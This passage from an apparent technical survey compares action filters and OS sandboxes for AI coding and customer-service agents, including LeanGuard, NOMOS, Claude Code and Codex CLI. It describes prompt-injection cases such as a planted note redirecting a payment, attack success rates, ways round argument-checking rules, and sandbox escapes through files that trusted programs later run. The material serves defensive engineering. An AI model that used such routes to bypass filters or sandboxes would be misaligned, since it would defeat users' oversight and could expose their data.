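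Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a filter for such calls in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. If *p*, *r* and *f* stand for the rules of each kind that apply to a call in context *c*, the decision is:

D(*c*) = allow ⇔ ⋁ *p*(*c*) ∧ ⋀ *r*(*c*) ∧ ⋀ ¬*f*(*c*) ∧ ErrorFree(*c*)

The filter allows an action only if at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition holds, and it has evaluated all of these rules without an error. Missing data therefore leads to a refusal.

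The context includes the session's history, so a rule can require an earlier event. In one example, a shopping agent reads a planted note and tries to charge the price difference on an exchange to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the action because the customer has not confirmed the exchange and the card is not on the customer's account. A confirmation covers one exact action and works only once, and text in a tool's output never counts as evidence that the customer agreed.

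Sankar and colleagues proved that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formal meaning of the policy, and Lean checked the proof. The guarantee depends on LeanGuard receiving accurate data about accounts and orders, and on every consequential call passing through it.

The evaluation used five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in retail, air travel and telecoms. Without a filter, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. With LeanGuard, no forbidden calls took effect. The theorem already implies this result, because the policy LeanGuard enforced also defined which calls were forbidden.

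A separate language-model judge provided a less circular measure by comparing the agents' actions with the benchmark's original written policy. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it. Some of the 6.5% were the judge's mistakes, and others involved requirements that the formal policy left out.

Agents also completed more tasks when LeanGuard explained its refusals. They completed 70.9% when it named the broken rule and gave a hint, 68.9% when it only refused, and 72.7% without a filter. Lean could also search for a permitted version of a refused call, and found one for 88 of 252 calls with unsuitable values, typically in 2 milliseconds. Sankar and colleagues ran this search only on recorded sessions, so its effect on a working agent is unknown.

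On DTap, a benchmark of prompt injection and other attacks, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. It also cut the completion rate of harmless tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the policy in this test allowed no changes. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely required changes, their completion rate stayed at about 75% while attack success fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The overall results therefore reflect this restrictive policy more than the method.

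LeanGuard refused general shell commands because it could not determine their effects. Calls to such tools made up 13% of the calls it stopped in attacks on DTap. A coding agent could use typed calls to read files or run a fixed set of tests, but its developer would still need something like ShellPlan or a sandbox for everything else.

### NOMOS and the translation of written policies

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary language, and somebody has to turn them into rules. For LeanGuard, a language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automated most of this work and measured how often the translation goes wrong.

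1. NOMOS divides the written policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times.
3. A program checks every proposed rule against the descriptions of the available tools. It repairs or rejects rules that could not work.
4. NOMOS keeps the rules that most of the five attempts agree on and loads them into the filter.

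For example, the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-changing tool when the booking is in basic economy. While the agent works, the filter checks such conditions in microseconds without calling a language model. It uses only facts from real tool results and the user's messages, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule by claiming that the user agreed.

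The check in the third step found defects in 37% of the proposed rules for the airline policy and 13% of those for the retail policy. One retail rule required the agent to authenticate a customer before using any tool, including the two tools that look customers up to authenticate them, so the filter would have blocked every conversation from the start. Another rule required the customer's approval before the agent could check a flight's status.

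Some bad rules pass that check because they are workable but mean the wrong thing. A telecoms policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule instead prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they made sense. Yu and colleagues found this by replaying the rule on recorded sessions, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. A rule that permits too much would not stand out in replay, because it causes no refusals.

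On τ²-bench, NOMOS reduced the share of changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for airlines and from 30.8% to 6.9% for retail. Yu and colleagues measured this with a separate set of handwritten rules, so the filter was not scored by its own rules. The airline agent also made a third as many changes as before. It still completed 47.6% of tasks, up from 39.2%, although the difference on single attempts was not statistically significant.

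In retail, 21 of the 40 remaining violations broke two clauses that NOMOS had never turned into rules. The filter worked correctly in these cases, but it had no rules for those clauses.

### When the written policy is wrong or unclear

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own. Their banking policy permits transfers to accounts that the user has named or paid before. With this policy, the share of attacks that reached the attacker's goal fell from 46.5% to zero. But in 8 of 288 cases, the agent sent an injected payment that the policy permitted because the user had paid the recipient before.

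The same policy refused some payments that users wanted. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the account number appeared only in that file, just as an attacker's number would, so the filter blocked both. Yu and colleagues also tested Progent, a system in which a language model writes new rules for each request. It let attacks succeed in 5.6% of cases, most of them bill payments, because a request to pay a bill does not specify the correct account.

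A stricter policy can prevent such attacks, but it can also stop many harmless tasks from working. In AgentDojo's tests on the messaging service Slack, one version of the NOMOS rules let attacks run in 15 of 105 cases, and 57.1% of harmless tasks still worked. A broader version, which refused any destination the user had not named, stopped all the attacks, but only 14.3% of harmless tasks worked. The filter enforced both versions correctly, and the choice between them depends on how the organisation uses Slack.

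People who agree on a policy's wording may still disagree about what it requires. The τ²-bench policies require agents to get a customer's confirmation before making changes. Agents without a filter broke the airline policy in 66.3% of their changes if each change needs its own confirmation, but in 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several changes announced together. A theorem prover can show that a filter follows either reading, but the airline has to decide which one it meant.

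## Limits enforced by the operating system

ShellPlan's guarantees do not cover what a project's own code does. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a running process can use. The kernel applies those limits each time the process makes a request, so the sandbox does not have to predict what the code will do.

### How the kernel refuses a file write

A program has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to write to a disk or open a network connection. If an agent runs `python3 report.py` in a read-only sandbox on Linux and the script tries to save its results in `report.txt`, the kernel rejects the request.

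1. Before the command starts, the host program creates a new process with limits attached. Here they allow the process to read files but not to change them, and the process cannot lift them later.
2. The process starts the shell, and the shell starts Python. Both inherit the limits.
3. Python runs the script, which asks the kernel to open `report.txt` for writing.
4. The kernel works out which file the name refers to, following any symbolic links.
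5. The kernel compares the request with the process's limits and refuses it.
6. Python prints an error such as "Read-only file system", and the host program passes it to the model.

The wording of the command does not affect this decision. If the agent had put the script's name in a variable or written the script in another language, the kernel would still have received a request to open `report.txt`.

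Let W be the set of locations where the sandbox permits writing, and F(*s*, σ) the files that the processes started by command *s* change in state σ. If the kernel enforces the limits correctly, then for every *s* and σ:

F(*s*, σ) ⊆ W

In a read-only sandbox, W is empty, so no command can change a file. Unlike ShellPlan's bound on file changes, this bound does not require an assumption about how each permitted program behaves. It depends on the kernel, however, and covers only what the sandboxed processes do themselves.

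### Permission rules and sandbox settings in Claude Code

Claude Code has both a text filter and an optional sandbox, which uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. According to Anthropic, they cover different things:

| | Permission rules | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| What they cover | every tool | shell commands and the processes they start |
| When they apply | before a tool runs | while a process runs |
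| What they check | the command's text or the tool's parameters | the file or host that a process requests |
| A Python script that opens a forbidden file | not stopped | stopped |
| Claude's own file-editing tool | covered | not covered |
| A push to a permitted code-hosting site | can require approval | allowed |

A user who wants to keep a file secret should ban reading it with a permission rule. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's limits, so the ban covers both the built-in reading tool and shell commands. A ban in the sandbox settings alone does not cover the built-in tool.

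By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords, unless the user blocks those files. They cannot contact any website until someone permits it. Their connections go through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each host.

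The file and network limits depend on each other. A command that reads a password cannot send it out if the network is closed. But with unlimited write access, it could change a file that another program later runs with full network access. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to certain files even inside the project, and allow rules cannot override this. These files include the agent's own settings, shell startup files and the scripts that git runs automatically.

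Claude Code can also let a command use a password without reading it. The command receives a placeholder, and the proxy substitutes the real password in requests to approved hosts. This requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic.

These limits apply only if the sandbox is running. It is off by default and unavailable on native Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless an administrator has configured it not to start.

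Individual commands can also leave the sandbox. If a command fails there, Claude may retry it outside. In Manual mode the retry normally requires the user's approval, but an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. Users can also list command patterns that always run outside, with the user's full access. Mistakes in these patterns matter more than usual because the patterns determine whether the sandbox's limits apply at all. Claude Code reduces this risk by requiring every command in a line to match, and by keeping any line with a file redirection or command substitution in the sandbox.

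### Early checks between program and kernel

Developers first tried to build sandboxes, such as the early system Janus, by placing a check between programs and the kernel. MIT's *6.1810 2025 Lecture 7* (2025) explains that Janus addressed the risk that a web browser might open a downloaded document in a viewer that let documents read other files and start programs. Whoever wrote the document could then choose actions that the user never requested, as with prompt injection.

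Janus intercepted system calls, a method called system-call interposition. When a program asked to open a file, a small addition to the kernel paused the program and notified a separate monitoring program. The monitor compared the request with a policy, and the kernel either carried it out or returned an error.

Garfinkel's *Traps and Pitfalls* (2003) describes what went wrong over several versions of Janus. Some errors came from duplicating the kernel's work, and these resemble parsing mismatches. Janus kept its own record of which network protocol each connection used, but its programmers had overlooked one way for a program to change the protocol, so the record could be wrong. They had long experience with Unix, and other people had read the code, yet nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. Janus also sometimes misidentified the file that a name referred to. In both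 cases the solution was to get the answer from the kernel.

Other errors came from the size of the interface. A program that could not open a file might get a helper program outside the sandbox to open it. Garfinkel also describes three successive sets of restrictions on symbolic links. Each left a gap because other file operations could produce the same result.

Refusing a request could itself cause harm. Some programs start with administrator rights and then send the kernel a request to drop them. If a sandbox refuses that request and the program ignores the error, the program keeps running with rights its author meant it to give up. Garfinkel found several common programs that ignored such errors, and recommended that a sandbox either grant these requests or stop the program.

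### The gap between check and use

Janus also had a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw. After Janus approved a request but before the kernel carried it out, another process could change what the request referred to, for example by pointing a link at a different file. The kernel would then act on something Janus had not checked.

Watson's 2007 paper *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* showed that these vulnerabilities were common and practical to exploit. It covers GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG, three systems that placed checks around system calls. Each system read the details of a request separately from the kernel code that carried it out, so the check and the kernel could receive different values. Of the 23 checking modules supplied with GSWTK, 16 had at least one flaw. Watson confirmed some of these flaws by experiment and identified the rest by inspection. Some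 flaws let a program break the access rules, and others caused the security log to record the wrong action.

A faster check would not have solved the problem. The gap lasted over 30 microseconds in Systrace, which consulted a separate program, but often only 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles in GSWTK, or about 2 to 5 microseconds on Watson's machine. Watson's attacks succeeded every time on both. The modules that Watson lists as safe relied only on values that a program could not change after the check, such as the number identifying the type of system call.

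Developers had tried to protect the details of a request while the kernel processed it. Locking the memory that held them could disrupt legitimate programs that did several things at once, and copying everything in advance slowed the system. Neither measure helped if the details stayed the same but the file they referred to changed.

Watson concluded that the check belonged inside the kernel, at the point where the kernel uses the file or connection. The kernel can then lock the object so that nothing changes between the check and the action. Several systems already worked this way, including SELinux, the Linux Security Modules framework, and the TrustedBSD framework, which Watson had helped design and which was used in FreeBSD and Mac OS X. Watson noted that such frameworks do not prevent every timing error, but they let developers avoid this kind. Codex CLI's Linux sandbox uses Landlock,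 a Linux security module.

Interposition is still used to monitor and modify programs, and it is still difficult. *Clair Obscur* (Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and Dionysiou) reports that earlier tools cannot reliably intercept every system call.

The gap between check and use is much longer for an action filter than it was for Janus. If the filter escalates a command, minutes may pass before a person answers, and the files that the command names can change in the meantime. When Claude Code's file tools open an approved file, they therefore confirm that its path still leads to the location they checked. ShellPlan also repeats its check when it opens a file. Li tested this over 1,000 rounds while another program kept replacing a folder with a link. ShellPlan never wrote outside the project, but 741 rounds ended in unhandled errors.

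### Measurements of Codex CLI's sandbox

Li tested Codex CLI's Linux sandbox separately from the tool's text filter, in two modes. Read-only mode should prevent all file changes. Workspace-write mode should permit ordinary edits in the project but protect git's metadata, the files where git keeps its settings and history. The table shows how many commands made a lasting change to the monitored files.

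| Commands | Number | Read-only mode | Workspace-write mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations from published advisories | 33 | 0 | 2 |
| Less obvious functions of ordinary programs | 55 | 0 | 4 |
| Changes to project files | 28 | 0 | 20 |

The read-only sandbox stopped every change. In workspace-write mode, the 28 commands in the last row were 20 ordinary edits, which all succeeded, and 8 attempts to change git's metadata, which all failed. The four changes in the second row were also inside the project. In a larger set of 968 attack commands, none changed a monitored location outside the project.

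The sandbox blocked these writes without any list of program options, whereas the eight text filters in Li's study each wrongly approved between 9 and 47 of the same 55 commands.

The comparison somewhat favours the sandbox, because only the filters' results include prohibited program starts. The tests ran offline, so they do not cover network limits. Li also chose the commands to mislead text filters, not to break out of a sandbox, so the tests were not designed to find, for instance, a kernel flaw that could let a process escape its limits.

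A read-only sandbox suits an agent that answers questions about code, but an agent that fixes bugs has to write files. Developers therefore rely mostly on workspace-write mode, which lets the agent change project files. They also need the sandbox to stay on, but Codex CLI let a matching allow rule disable it.

### Security-testing agents that check only arguments

*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, June 2026) examined 12 open-source agents that look for weaknesses in other computer systems. Seven had rules meant to limit what the agent could do, such as bans on destructive commands or on contacting sensitive websites. All seven enforced these rules in the host program, mostly by checking the arguments of tool calls, and the researchers could get around every one.

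One agent came with a list of about 150 sensitive domains, including government and bank websites. Its host program compared each proposed action with the list, but nothing monitored the network traffic of the environment where commands ran. If an attacker got the agent to run the attacker's code there, that code could contact any site without making a tool call, and the agent's interface would not show it to the user.

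Pasquini and colleagues recommend that the operating system enforce the rules in the environment where commands run, and that neither the model nor its commands be able to change them. They also propose requiring all network traffic to pass through a proxy outside that environment. Claude Code has a similar arrangement for sandboxed commands.

The researchers assumed that the attacker controlled the system under test. This is a natural assumption for agents that connect to hostile machines, but it makes attacks more likely than they are in ordinary programming. Agents outside security testing have the same weakness if they check only tool calls, because the code they run goes unchecked.

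### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox treats all changes within its permitted area alike. If an agent may write to a project folder, it can fix a bug there or delete a week's work, and the kernel has no information about which the user wanted. A user can shrink the area, for example by protecting finished files, but the agent still needs write access to the files it is supposed to edit.

Access to a permitted website allows uploads as well as downloads. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the host's name, because the connection is encrypted. The program making the connection supplies that name, and Anthropic warns that a program might use this to reach a host that is not permitted. A company can install its own proxy to inspect the contents, but Claude Code's domain lists do not apply to traffic that goes through that proxy.

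Programs outside the sandbox can also act on files written inside it. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a Pillar Security report, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity could escape the sandbox by writing something that a trusted program outside later ran or loaded. Claude Code partly addresses this problem with a denylist of protected files, but a new editor extension may load a file that is not on the list.

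Garfinkel's concern about helper programs also still applies. Anthropic warns that a user who lets sandboxed commands connect to the service that controls Docker effectively gives them access to the whole machine.

Sandboxes also prevent some legitimate work. Docker does not run inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database clients cannot connect from it, even to a permitted host. Users who need these tools have to run them outside the sandbox, where only the permission rules and the user's judgement apply.

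### Reasons to keep a text filter

A text filter can require approval for actions that the sandbox permits. For example, with Claude Code's sandbox on, a rule can still require approval before `git push`, which sends the user's work to a shared server. Claude Code also still applies its usual permission checks to commands it recognises as deleting critical folders. Permission rules also cover Claude's own file and web tools, which the sandbox does not cover.

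A rule-based filter helps only if its rules match the actions it needs to catch. Of the 28 commands that changed project files, Codex CLI's built-in danger check classified 27 as safe to run without asking.

A filter can also stop a command before any of it runs. Suppose an agent writes one line that deletes the old version of a program from the project and then copies the new version to a folder outside the project. The sandbox allows the deletion and blocks the copy, leaving the user with neither version where it should be. A filter with a rule about the second step can refuse the whole line. Like the deny rules discussed earlier, this works best against accidents.

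A filter can report which rule a command broke, while the kernel returns only a short error. On Linux, a database client that the sandbox has cut off may print "Network is unreachable", which looks like an ordinary fault, and an agent might spend several steps trying to repair the connection. But the benefit of an explanation can be modest, as it was for LeanGuard's agents. The program that runs the sandbox can also add explanations, as Claude Code does by naming the host whenever its proxy blocks a connection.

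Pasquini and colleagues argue that detailed rules about commands add little security and slow the agent down if the commands run in a disposable environment with no secrets and a restricted network. This is persuasive for a temporary container that holds a copy of a project, because the user can discard the container if something goes wrong. It is less persuasive for a developer's own machine, where the project folder may contain the only copy of recent work.

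On such a machine, a sandbox lets the developer use a much shorter list of rules. Commands that only read or edit project files can run without a prompt, and the filter can prompt only for actions such as publishing a package, pushing to a shared branch or deleting many files. These actions are rare enough in most sessions that a person may still read each prompt before answering it.
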